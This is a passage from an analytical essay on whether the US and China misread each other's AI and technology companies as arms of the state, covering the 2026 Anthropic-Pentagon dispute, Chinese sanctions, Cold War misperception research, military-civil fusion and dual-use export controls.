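The Fudan researchers also relayed reports that the military had used these products in war. It reportedly used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A Pentagon official said that US forces had used Palantir's Maven system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. The researchers discussed an explosion at a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed at least 165 people, but declined to blame an AI system because there was too little public evidence. They also conceded that a company with a veto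 over military operations would be making security decisions without a democratic mandate.

In March 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its geopolitical, political and military targets (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). This comes close to claiming that the US government directs the companies, although Mao did not say whether they had agreed.

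Eight days later Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the state news agency's English account, reports that Jiang warned against unrestricted military use and against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. International coverage was more dramatic, and Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) led with a comparison to the film that does not appear in Xinhua's account. Jiang was criticising the Pentagon, and if it had to demand the companies' cooperation, they were not already acting as its instruments.

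Only some of these sources speak for the Chinese state. Mao and Jiang do, so their words are the government's public position, though a government may say things about a rival that it does not privately believe. Global Times is close to the Party, but its reporters and the experts they interview do not set policy. Zhao and Shi wrote as individuals in China Daily, a state-run newspaper, with notes saying that their views were not necessarily the paper's. Their publication there suggests that the authorities find the argument acceptable and perhaps useful, but it doesn't show that anyone in government acts on it. An American analyst who quoted a lecturer at a provincial Party school as "Beijing's view" would be making the mistake of perceived centralisation.

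### Chinese readings of the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in March 2026 gave Chinese commentators much better material than the contracts had. *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, analysed Chinese articles on social media and in official and semi-official outlets in the weeks after the dispute began.

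Chinese analysts made the argument most awkward for Washington by turning the American argument about compulsion around. They asked why anyone should trust American AI if the US government can compel access to it. The Atlantic Council thought the analysts had identified a real contradiction, because American labs promote their safety and independence as advantages over competitors.

The argument has force even if the US government has much less power over companies than the Chinese government does. A hospital or ministry in a third country that buys an American model mainly cares whether Washington could interfere with the model, and the dispute showed that Washington was willing to punish a lab for refusing its terms. The dispute is weaker evidence that the US government can compel access, because Anthropic kept its restrictions and won in court. Foreign customers may have more reason to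 worry about the labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms without resisting.

Several commentators thought Anthropic had helped cause its own trouble. To win favourable regulation and government partnerships, American labs tell Washington that AI is vital to national security. The commentators argued that officials who accept this have a reason to demand control of the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A government that took the comparison literally would be unlikely to let a private company set the conditions for using AI. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese scholar, said that "national security" had become a political tool for making companies serve the US government's interests.

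This argument explains how a company could start as a willing supplier and later come under pressure to take direction. It fits Anthropic's experience fairly well, up to the point where the company refused.

Other commentators went further and said that the state always wins a conflict with a company's ethics. They cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop a promise to pause training whenever its models reached certain danger thresholds. This is a bad example because the promise was about when Anthropic would train new models, while the Pentagon wanted to remove limits on how the military could use existing ones, and Anthropic kept those limits.

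Chinese outlets also drew a different lesson from the same events, with one saying they revealed the "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". That reading is hard to reconcile with a unified tech-security complex, because the Pentagon would not have needed to blacklist one of its own suppliers if it and the labs were working to a common plan. Both readings could be true if Washington wants to control the labs and is bad at it. But then a lab's behaviour is a poor guide to what Washington wants, and the Chinese case is much less useful for predicting American policy.

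The Atlantic Council observed that the Chinese authorities benefit from presenting American governance as chaotic and American military AI as dangerous, especially to audiences at home. This may help explain why the Chinese press published both readings without resolving the contradiction.

According to the newsletter article *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, the main reaction on Chinese social media was irony. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of copying its models on the same day that Hegseth summoned it to the Pentagon, and it was then threatened with a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries' companies such as Huawei. Anthropic was campaigning against Chinese labs while fighting its own government, which suggests that its hostility to the labs came from its own views and commercial interests at least as much as from Washington.

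Some experts treated the dispute as a safety problem and said little about who controlled whom. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan, told China Daily that current language models are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). This is close to Anthropic's position. Jiang wanted the major powers to talk and agree on international "red lines" for military AI.

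### The June 2026 sanctions

Chinese officials use the accusation that American AI companies serve the Pentagon to answer American criticism, to argue for AI rules centred on the United Nations, and to justify stronger cyber defences. In June 2026 they had a chance to give it legal effect. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list). Two weeks later China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, put ten American companies it called "military-related" on its export control list, citing the Pentagon's decision as one reason.

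The order bans anyone, in any country, from supplying the ten with dual-use items that originate in China, although exporters can apply for exceptions. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026), a newsletter that translated the order, gives all ten names:

- Aveox
- Red Cat Holdings
- Teal Drones
- IMSAR
- Jaia Robotics
- Ball Aerospace & Technologies
- Oshkosh Defense
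- L3Harris Maritime Services
- MP Materials
- USA Rare Earth

None of them develops general-purpose AI models. The closest are probably Teal, which makes drones, and Jaia, which Caixin's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to 10 U.S. Entities* (2026) describes as a developer of autonomous underwater vehicles.

On the same day, China's finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the 46 as defence contractors and their affiliates. This second list includes Shield AI, a defence company that builds AI for autonomous flight and so is an AI developer in the broad sense. Neither Arnold & Porter nor Geopolitechs mentions a frontier lab among the 46.

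It is unclear why Beijing left the labs out. Sanctions might have done them little harm, but that was also true of most of the companies it chose, because the United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989 and those companies had almost no Chinese government business to lose. MOFCOM also applied the official label, "military-related", to two rare-earth miners, so it could easily have applied it to OpenAI or Google, which have Pentagon contracts.

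More likely, Beijing wanted to avoid a larger dispute. Arnold & Porter noted that the measures concentrated on defence, where there was already little trade, and on American rare-earth producers that were trying to reduce their dependence on China, and thought this might show that Beijing saw little benefit in escalation. Geopolitechs had put the chance of any retaliation at only about 30 percent and judged the eventual response "largely symbolic". Chinese officials may also not regard the labs as military companies, whatever commentators write. The public record does not settle which explanation is right, but the Chinese government has been more cautious in its sanctions than in its rhetoric.

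The restraint also kept China's position more consistent. Two days after the sanctions, Alibaba told Global Times that it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy. In Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), Chinese trade expert Li Yong accused American politicians of labelling companies based on "subjective speculation". Beijing would have found that complaint harder to make if it had just listed OpenAI as a military company because of a Pentagon contract and an executive's part-time service in the Army Reserve.

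Beijing could still extend the measures. The procurement ban was China's first on American companies, and it exempted goods that American-owned firms make in China. Geopolitechs read the ban as a warning that American companies outside the defence industry could lose sales to Chinese public bodies if Washington kept adding to its lists.

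## The case that each side misreads the other's companies

American officials and Chinese writers have reached much the same conclusion, that the other country's technology companies are arms of the state. Both could be right. But research from the Cold War suggests that officials make predictable mistakes when they judge a rival, and that these mistakes could lead both sides to this conclusion even on poor evidence.

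### Why a rival looks more organised than it is

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described many of these mistakes in a 1968 article, *Hypotheses on Misperception*. One of his hypotheses is that people see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They fit too many events into a single pattern and overestimate how closely the other side follows a policy.

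Jervis thought unfamiliarity was part of the reason. Officials have watched their own government's policies come out of bargaining and misunderstandings, but they see only the end result of another government's decisions, so they construct a rational plan to explain it. He noted the same mistake in domestic life. In labour disputes each side may wrongly believe that someone higher up controls the other, and Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to think the other party is more disciplined.

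One of his historical cases resembles the problem of interpreting companies' conduct. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so both became more suspicious. An official who treats a private AI company's conduct as state policy assumes even more, since the agents in Samoa at least worked for their governments.

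Richards Heuer gave CIA analysts a similar warning in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986, based on research in cognitive psychology. One chapter, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published as *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), compares an analyst to a historian who must build a story from fragments. Analysts tend to prefer a story in which a government follows a plan, because it is more coherent than one full of blunders and coincidences. Evidence of the blunders often comes out only years later, in memoirs and released documents.

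Heuer gives the example of Londoners in the Second World War, who thought they saw a pattern in where German bombs fell and often relied on it when deciding where to live. The Germans presumably did intend a pattern, but their aims changed and they did not always achieve them, and a post-war study found that the hits were close to random. Chinese AI companies may present a similar problem. The government certainly has a strategy for them, but an analyst cannot assume that any one company's behaviour reveals it.

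Heuer also found that people tend to explain others' behaviour by their character and their own by their circumstances. He expected Soviet leaders to see their invasion of Afghanistan as a response to threats in the region, and Americans to see it as the act of an expansionist regime. Similarly, an American official might think that OpenAI took a Pentagon contract because it was good business, but that Baidu set up a laboratory with a state-owned defence conglomerate because Chinese companies serve the state. That could be true of Baidu, but the official should look for a commercial motive in both cases before deciding.

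### Mirror images and mirror imaging

In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner published an account of his conversations with ordinary people in the Soviet Union the previous summer. He found that their picture of America closely matched the American picture of the Soviet Union, and he called this a "mirror image". People on each side thought that the other country was the aggressor, that its government deceived and exploited its people, and that nobody could trust it.

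Mirror imaging means assuming that another country is much like one's own. Despite the similar name, it is nearly the opposite of what Bronfenbrenner described, since his subjects thought the other country was very different from theirs. Heuer warned analysts against filling gaps in their knowledge of a foreign government by assuming it would do what their own government would.

In September 1962, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, mistakenly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kent later wrote that even in hindsight many people found it extremely difficult to follow the Soviet leaders' logic. Looking back on his defence of the estimate, the CIA warns analysts not to expect foreign leaders "to act like us".

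Popular use blurs the two terms. Baroch's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (1982), a critique of American policy towards the Soviet Union, uses Bronfenbrenner's phrase in its title. But one of its targets, the 1960s "convergence myth" that the two systems were growing alike, is a mistake about similarity.

Mirror imaging leads analysts in the two countries to opposite mistakes about AI companies. A Chinese analyst makes the mistake of assuming that American labs take guidance from their government as Chinese companies do. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in 2026 of copying its models, for instance, such an analyst might have suspected that Washington had arranged the accusation, although Anthropic was then in a dispute with its own government.

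Americans misread Chinese companies when they assume those companies are as independent as American ones. A hospital manager might read DeepSeek's privacy policy as if an American company had written it, and expect DeepSeek to go to court before handing patients' data to the security services. A Chinese company is far less likely to win such a case, so the same policy gives patients less protection.

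An American who sees every Chinese AI company as part of one plan is making a different error, perceived centralisation. It differs from mirror imaging because someone who assumed that China worked like America would not expect its companies to act in unison. The "national team" in AI shows how the error could arise. According to CNAS, Baidu focused on autonomous vehicles, Alibaba's cloud business on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on voice technology. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all went on to develop competing general-purpose models, though an American who took this division of labour as the plan for the industry might have expected the companies to stay in their own fields.

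The two errors bias an American analyst in opposite directions, because one makes Chinese companies look too independent and the other makes them look too obedient. Both errors lead a Chinese analyst to exaggerate Washington's control over the American labs, which is a reason to expect larger misreadings in Beijing than in Washington. But a Chinese analyst also knows that companies at home sometimes stall, as Didi did when it gave the regulator printouts, and might expect some resistance from American companies too.

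Some evidence suggests that each side thinks the other is better organised. In 2021 CNAS reported that Chinese leaders and experts still regarded the United States as the country with the highest level of "fusion", while American policymakers were alarmed by China's.

Explaining one's own system to the other side may not help much. Jervis observed that Communist and Western leaders each knew how the other side described its own system but did not believe it. Evidence can fail to persuade for the same reason. Some Chinese commentators concluded from the Anthropic dispute that the state always defeats a company's ethics, although Anthropic was still refusing the Pentagon's terms.

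### How far fusion had got by 2021

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in the 2021 CNAS brief that American officials had made fusion sound more complete and more coercive than it was. They called it "primarily aspirational". They saw Xi's attention to the policy as a sign of weakness, because he seems to have made it a national strategy after earlier attempts to open the defence industry to private firms had stalled. He wanted "top-level design", a system planned from the centre, but the result was inconsistent local policies. Large state-owned companies kept their monopolies, and private firms that wanted military work struggled with red tape.

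They also corrected a claim by the investor Peter Thiel that an amendment to China's constitution required researchers to share all their work with the PLA. Thiel had apparently confused the national constitution with the Communist Party's, and even the Party's mentions military-civil fusion only as one item in a list of strategies that includes rural revitalisation. Chinese experts were complaining that fusion lacked adequate legal standing, which would make little sense if the law already forced every company to take part.

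Their most useful point is that coercion and success are separate questions. Pence and Pompeo conflated them, presenting fusion as both compulsory and effective. But a government may be able to seize a company's invention without being able to make the company keep inventing for it, and fear of seizure may make companies less willing to cooperate. Jervis had advised officials to be suspicious when several logically unconnected beliefs all support the same conclusion, because the combination may reflect psychology more than evidence.

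Kania and Laskai acknowledged that some Chinese AI companies work with the military. In their CNAS brief, they write that Baidu's joint laboratory with the defence conglomerate CETC reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek helped organise a contest, directed by a PLA department, on machine reading for military intelligence. Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres for military-civil fusion projects.

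These examples show a limit of their best-known figure, the estimate that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019. The estimate counts every firm equally, but a handful of leading AI developers could matter more to the PLA than hundreds of small suppliers. So although it is good evidence against the claim that nearly every Chinese company takes part, it is weak evidence about whether Baidu or Alibaba does.

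### What China copied from the United States

Kania's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, published in The Strategy Bridge two years earlier, had argued that fusion partly imitated American practice. Chinese defence scholars still cited a 1990s report on civil-military integration by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress. Chinese accounts described a new science and technology commission under the PLA's leadership as a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The commission set up a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen to find commercial technology. Some Chinese reports called the group "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley.

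Chinese military researchers routinely describe American policies as "American military-civil fusion", and Kania found that Chinese colleagues often claimed not to understand why Washington objected to something so familiar. China's foreign ministry has made the same argument. Kania and Laskai's Defense One article *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021) quotes the ministry's spokesperson Hua Chunying as calling such policies common practice, including in the United States.

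The researchers' phrase may itself be mirror imaging. American cooperation between companies and the military grew over decades, starting in the Second World War, whereas Chinese governments, from the national level down to cities, are trying to build it quickly by plan. Fusion also covers more than American cooperation does. The Strategy Bridge mentions e-commerce companies that supplied drones for air force logistics, and shipping companies that joined drills for carrying troops and equipment across the sea, a capability China could use in an invasion of Taiwan.

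Kania also accepted Ford's point that Chinese companies could not resist military work as American ones could. Yet in 2019, on public evidence, some of China's leading technology companies seemed less directly involved in defence work than a comparison with their American counterparts might suggest. The Chinese state could apparently demand more military work than these companies appeared to be doing.

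### Why American fears could still be right

Several specialists think fusion has advanced since Kania and Laskai described it in 2021. In 2023 Kania herself told a commission that advises Congress that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States, and that it could have the most effect in newer fields such as AI, robotics and space. Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul argued in *Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Military* (2025), listed as a CSET article, that China is rapidly bringing civilian technology into its armed forces.

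Military-civil fusion may also have a successor. In *Back to the Future*, Tai Ming Cheung (2025) describes "National Strategic Integration", a programme to join civilian and military systems across much of the economy. He reports that leaders from the defence industry have moved into the Politburo, senior provincial posts and important ministries. These appointments are a sign of the military's growing political influence, but they don't show what officials ask of any particular AI company. Cheung calls the programme opaque and in its infancy, so it would be premature to treat it as finished, as it was with fusion in 2021.

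Outsiders also have less public information than they once did. In 2021 CNAS said that institutions working with the military were fairly easy to identify because many advertised it. According to QOSHE, Chinese research organisations no longer advertise such work. Guangdong province's five-year plan, issued in January 2021, has no substantial passage on military-civil fusion, but an appendix mentions a separate, unpublished provincial plan for "deep development" of the policy. The essay infers that a national plan almost certainly exists too, which is plausible but unproven. A researcher who repeated the CNAS study today and found few military ties would still need to find out whether the companies had avoided military work or had only stopped talking about it.

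Jervis recognised that the theory of misperception is limited because a person can reason in a biased way and still reach the right answer. Robert Coulondre, the French ambassador in Berlin in 1939, was one of the few diplomats to appreciate the Nazi threat. Jervis found it hard to see any difference between the way Coulondre selected and interpreted information and the way the ambassadors who got it wrong did. Coulondre had started from a better theory. An American official who fits every new fact about Alibaba into a single pattern may therefore be reasoning badly and still be right that the pattern exists.

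Both sides can make the same mistake even if the two systems differ. If an American exaggerates Beijing's control over DeepSeek and a Chinese writer exaggerates Washington's control over OpenAI, Beijing may still have far more control than Washington. The psychology is a reason to check the evidence about each company, but it doesn't show how much to correct each account or that the truth must lie halfway between them.

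Jervis also thought that officials might be sensible to keep some of their suspicion. They tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, but they may judge that trusting a hostile state would be worse than an unnecessary arms race. He advised them to decide in advance what evidence would count against a theory. An official who believes that a Chinese lab carries out state policy could write down what the lab would do if it were acting commercially, such as dropping a military project that lost money, and then watch for it. He also suggested assigning some analysts to argue for an unpopular view, and thought this would work better if they believed the view themselves.

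### Whether the label can make itself true

Governments can also help create what they fear. Jervis described how one state may react to another out of fear, and the other takes the reaction as proof of hostility and becomes more threatening in turn. Kania and Laskai saw a similar danger for companies, writing in Defense One that cutting economic ties with China indiscriminately would probably make Beijing's task easier.

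The effect would be mainly financial. A Chinese company with customers abroad has a reason to avoid visible military work, because it may be able to earn far more in global markets than the state offers. If Washington labels it a military company anyway, it may lose foreign customers and investors, and with them its reason to avoid that work. Losing foreign investors could even make it eligible for more military work, since companies with foreign shareholders could not get the necessary licences when Kania and Laskai wrote. State orders and state investment funds could then replace the lost foreign sales and investment.

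The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 illustrates part of this mechanism. According to CNAS, it gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to demonstrate its loyalty, and seems to have contributed to the PLA's cybersecurity. CNAS attributes the move to Chinese officials' reluctance to work with companies that have overseas ties, and doesn't mention any American blacklist. The case suggests that a company may give up foreign investors to get closer to the Chinese state, but it doesn't show that an American label would push a company to do so.

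*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, by the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, offers a broader account in which governments drive the process. They use "party-state capitalism" to mean a system in which the Party puts political control over companies ahead of rapid growth. The Party extends its authority inside firms through changes to corporate governance and state-led finance, and it punishes business people who cross political "red lines". Their earlier article, *Party-state capitalism in China*, adds that the Party now also expects foreign corporations in China to follow its line.

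They explain the foreign reaction as a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes others feel less safe. The Party tightened its hold on companies to protect its own rule. Other governments saw those companies as a new tool that Beijing could use against them, and responded with investment reviews and restrictions on Chinese firms. In 2016 the European Commission still described Chinese companies' business in developed democracies as a "reciprocal benefit", but by 2019 it saw that business as a major security liability.

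This account suggests that treating a company as an arm of the state could make it one, whatever the company wants. Foreign restrictions could make Chinese leaders feel more threatened, and they could respond by tightening control over companies in strategic sectors, which would give foreign governments grounds for more restrictions. Pearson and colleagues find that this process mainly involves large companies that are in strategic industries or have dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, so AI developers would be among the first affected.

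The timing shows that American labels did not start the shift in China. Pearson and colleagues date the shift to the end of the 2000s and trace it partly to anxiety after the global financial crisis. The foreign backlash began in the mid-2010s, and American officials started their campaign against military-civil fusion in 2018. The labels may have reinforced the trend, but Xi's government had its own reasons for wanting more control. Pearson and colleagues also don't treat the backlash as a simple misunderstanding. They write that foreigners construed Chinese firms as part of the state's security resources "sometimes accurately".

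The large AI companies on the Pentagon's list have not so far behaved as the self-fulfilling argument predicts. A former White House official lobbies for Tencent, and Alibaba has sued the Pentagon, so both companies still seem to think their standing abroad is worth defending. But this is a weak test, because the list has few immediate legal consequences and so has not cut either company off from its foreign customers.

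Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List would provide a better test, because American firms need a licence to supply them. A researcher could measure how much of each company's revenue and capital came from the Chinese state before and after its listing. The comparison would also need similar unlisted companies, because the Party was expanding its role across the economy in the same years. Even then the results could mislead, because Washington does not choose companies at random. CNAS says Huawei has a history of links to the PLA, so close ties after its 2019 listing would not show that the listing had caused them.

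American pressure has had a clearer effect on openness, if QOSHE is right about why Beijing stopped mentioning military-civil fusion. Concealment can increase suspicion even if a company's conduct stays the same, because outsiders have more trouble telling which companies work with the PLA.

In Defense One, Kania and Laskai suggested rewarding Chinese companies with easier access to the American market if they stayed out of military-civil fusion, had transparent ownership and avoided building up Party organisations internally. They wanted Washington to define unacceptable behaviour clearly enough for a company to know what it would gain by avoiding it. The plan depends on companies having some choice and on American officials being able to check what they chose. It would also fail if Washington listed companies whatever they did, because a company that expects to be listed anyway gains nothing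 by turning the PLA down.

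## The case that a company's intent does not matter

An official who worries about misreading a company's intentions could leave them out of the decision. If a technology has military uses and a rival government could obtain it, the official can plan on the rival's armed forces having it. The plan would be the same whether the company's founder was a patriot or a pacifist. Ford's officials reasoned this way about nuclear exports. A US district judge took a similar view of the drone maker DJI, calling DJI's ban on military use irrelevant, although an appeals court later reversed the ruling in part. The argument is clearest for open-weight models, because an army can download one without telling the developer.

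The argument holds only if outsiders cannot reliably tell civilian from military activity. If they could, they would need to guard only against the military activity.

### What makes civilian and military work hard to tell apart

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high for a battleship, which looks nothing like a cargo vessel, and low for a net that clears debris from orbit, which closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

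A study of 24 military technologies examined why states agree to limit some and not others. States reached agreements on long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few other uses. They failed to agree on almost every technology that was widely used by both civilians and militaries and whose military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones, such as drones and cyber weapons. Inspections close enough to catch cheating would have exposed too many unrelated secrets. General-purpose AI probably belongs with these technologies, so a government cannot count on inspections to show whether a rival's lab is doing military work.

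Governments react to more than the technology itself. Taiwan has long dominated the manufacture of advanced chips, but this troubles Washington much less than China's progress does. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) argues that governments also judge the country that has the technology, and proposes two measures for this.

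"State-business relations" means how far private interests are subordinate to the state's objectives. Its indicators cover ownership, compulsion and direction, and include state shareholdings, Party cells inside companies, state control of credit, and laws that oblige companies to support the state.

"Civil-military integration" is the degree to which civilian and military industries share technology, factories and staff. Signs of it include a national strategy to promote it, armed forces that adopt commercial products, and former defence enterprises that now sell to civilians. The concept is closest to the claim about supply.

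A country can score high on one measure and low on the other, because a state-owned company may make only consumer goods and a private one only weapons. Kot argues that both affect what a rival fears. Where civilian and military industries are closely integrated, a civilian invention is likely to reach the armed forces through ordinary business. Where companies are subordinate to the state, the government can push the invention there even if business would not. In a country with both features, a company's civilian label won't reassure a rival, because a hostile government can hide military work behind it and a peaceful government has no convincing way to show that it isn't doing so.

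The rival then plans for the worst and treats the civilian technology as military. It either restricts the first country's access to the technology or speeds up its own development of it. The first country may then respond in kind, as in any security dilemma.

According to Kot, governments usually start by judging companies individually. If they keep finding hidden military ties, or see a blacklisted company return under a new name, they come to suspect every company from the same country.

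### What happened to American export controls

Kot tests the idea on American controls over technology sales to China, comparing three periods.

| Period in China | State and business | Civilian and military industry | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | No meaningful separation | Military needs dominate the economy | Total embargo until 1971 |
| Deng, Jiang and Hu | Easier to tell apart | Defence factories turn to civilian goods, then integration grows | Looser |
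| Xi | Harder to tell apart | Harder to tell apart | Tighter |

The best evidence comes from the years after 1989. Washington had stopped selling arms to China because of the Tiananmen crackdown, but American companies still wanted to sell to civilian customers there, so officials had to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. Under a 1996 rule, the limit on the power of computers that could be exported to China without a licence was three and a half times as high for civilian buyers as for military ones. The system was still permissive in 2020, when the United States exported about $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, 97.9 percent of it without a licence.

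Under Xi the distinction became harder to maintain. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712. Kot used a language model to sort the official reasons for listing, so the counts are approximate, but the increase is too large to be a sorting error.

In October 2022 the department went further and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. With that, American policy came to rest on the argument that a company's intent does not matter. The export control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, wrote that the government now regarded China's ability to make such chips as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

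The theory fits the 1980s less well. Washington loosened its controls then because it wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, and it even sold the PLA torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. Officials who were willing to arm the Chinese military had little reason to separate civilian buyers from military ones.

Hostility could also explain much of the pattern. After China entered the Korean War, American officials imposed an embargo and assumed that any Chinese economic gain would help the PLA, and hostility may have caused both. Kot acknowledges this problem and suggests comparing two equally hostile periods in which distinguishability differed, but no such pair may exist. Other motives also affected the listings. When Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and it also wanted concessions in trade talks.

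Kot's thesis is also limited because it measures how separate from the state Chinese companies looked to Americans, and appearances can mislead in either direction. In 1998 Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain to the former president George H. W. Bush that China was turning state enterprises into corporations, not privatising them. Bush reportedly dismissed the distinction, saying "we know what's going on". Many Western observers at the time likewise assumed that China worked as their own countries did, and so overestimated how independent Chinese companies were. The thesis is therefore better evidence of why American fears rose than of whether they were accurate.

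### The same measures applied to the United States

Civil-military integration is at least as deep in the United States as in China. In *Innovate to Dominate* (2022), which Kot cites, Tai Ming Cheung found that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. American AI companies that once refused military work now accept it, which Kot also counts as a sign of integration. The Pentagon's awards of July 2025 and its later agreements for classified networks strengthen that evidence. *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, urges the United States to improve "its own military-civil fusion strategy".

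The United States has no equivalent of the central commission that Xi heads. But Kot points out that such a commission is an ambiguous sign, because a government may set one up when its civilian and military industries are still far apart.

The two countries differ much more in state-business relations. American companies raise most of their money from private investors, who also dominate their boards. They have no party cells, and they can sue the government and win, as Anthropic did. Kot warns against overstating the contrast, because every state shapes its markets and Americans may exaggerate China's difference to flatter themselves. But the difference is real, and it matters a great deal to whether a government can force a company to act.

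A company's intent matters less to a military planner than whether a rival military can get its models. If the Pentagon can buy the best American models, a PLA planner should expect to face them in a war, just as an American planner should expect to face models that Beijing could requisition. The PLA planner can expect this without believing that OpenAI wants to serve the Pentagon or that the Pentagon could force it to.

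It is uncertain whether Chinese officials reason this way. Kot did not study their views in detail, but suggests that they see American business, government and military as closely blended, perhaps partly because Marxists do not regard economic and political power as separate. Kot also describes Chinese suspicion of the United States as fairly constant. If it stayed constant while American labs went from refusing military work to accepting it, the difficulty of telling companies apart from the state would explain Beijing's fears less well than it explains Washington's.

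### Guarding against a capability and inferring a plan

The argument is a good basis for precautions, such as keeping a foreign chatbot off government computers, and it can also be a basis for export controls. *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, calls military-civil fusion a "unique challenge to export controls" and urges more attention to dual-use technology. It also finds the existing limits on investment in China too weak, because investors bring management skills and business contacts as well as money. All of this could be right even if no Chinese company wanted to help the PLA.

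The argument depends only on whether a company has technology that an army could use and whether the company's government could obtain it, so it cannot show what a government is planning. Every advanced AI company in either country meets both conditions.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain Chinese lab belongs to a crash programme for military AI. The analyst then learns that the lab's models would be useful to the PLA and that the PLA could get them. Both facts would almost certainly be true whether the lab belonged to such a programme or only sold chatbots to online shops. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds only to the extent that it is more likely in one case than in the other, so the estimate should stay at about 20 percent.

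Evidence about how a state deploys a technology can be more informative. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the 1970s American and Soviet space rockets used much the same technology as missiles, but the civilian launch sites stood above ground and looked nothing like missile silos. AI offers fewer such clues, because a data centre that trains a model for the PLA may look the same as one that trains a shopping assistant.

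An analyst can also study the government directly. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese policy documents make deeper military-civil fusion one of two core tasks for the next phase of military reform. Cheung connects the wider push for military preparedness to Xi's 2023 call for "extreme thinking". This is evidence that Beijing wants civilian technology for its armed forces, but not that any particular lab is working on it.

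Ignoring intent also harms civilian buyers and American sellers. Under the rules of the 1990s, a Chinese buyer could get American technology more easily if it was genuinely civilian. The 2022 controls made the buyer's purpose much less important, so civilian companies lost access along with military ones. American companies also lose sales. Officials who wanted looser controls in the 1990s argued that foreign competitors would take those sales, and that weaker American technology companies would eventually mean a weaker American military.

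The other side may also see a precaution as an attack. Kot quotes a semiconductor expert who said that five years earlier he would have called the 2022 rules an act of war. China-US Focus describes a similar problem with military AI, where each side's new deployments push the other to spend as much or more, and both could "win the race but lose security". The argument also applies to both sides, so an American official who would keep DeepSeek off government computers, whatever its founder wants, has no good objection if Beijing does the same to ChatGPT.

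### Whether officials claim only precaution

Defenders of the controls reply that they are arguing only for precaution, and some officials have been careful to say so. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in November 2022 that the new chip controls were aimed at China's military capacity and that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling". Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that the United States did not intend the controls to stifle China's economic modernisation. The Commerce Department justified the rules by pointing to the PLA's use of supercomputers in designing weapons, a justification that does not depend on what any company or government plans to do next.

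Other officials have claimed more. *Preventing U.S. Industry's Exploitation by China's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy*, the text of a speech on Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, describes fusion as part of the Communist Party's "broader geopolitical agenda" of taking the leading role in world affairs by 2049. This claim about intent is better founded than most because it cites Xi's own goal of a military superior to any other by mid-century. It goes too far only if someone uses it to explain what a particular company does.

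The case for precaution does not depend on the claim by Antony Blinken, a former secretary of state, that in China there is "really no distinction between private companies and the state". Taken literally, that would make every product launch by a Chinese company an act of government. An anonymous State Department official also made a claim about intent in 2025, saying that DeepSeek had "willingly" helped the PLA.

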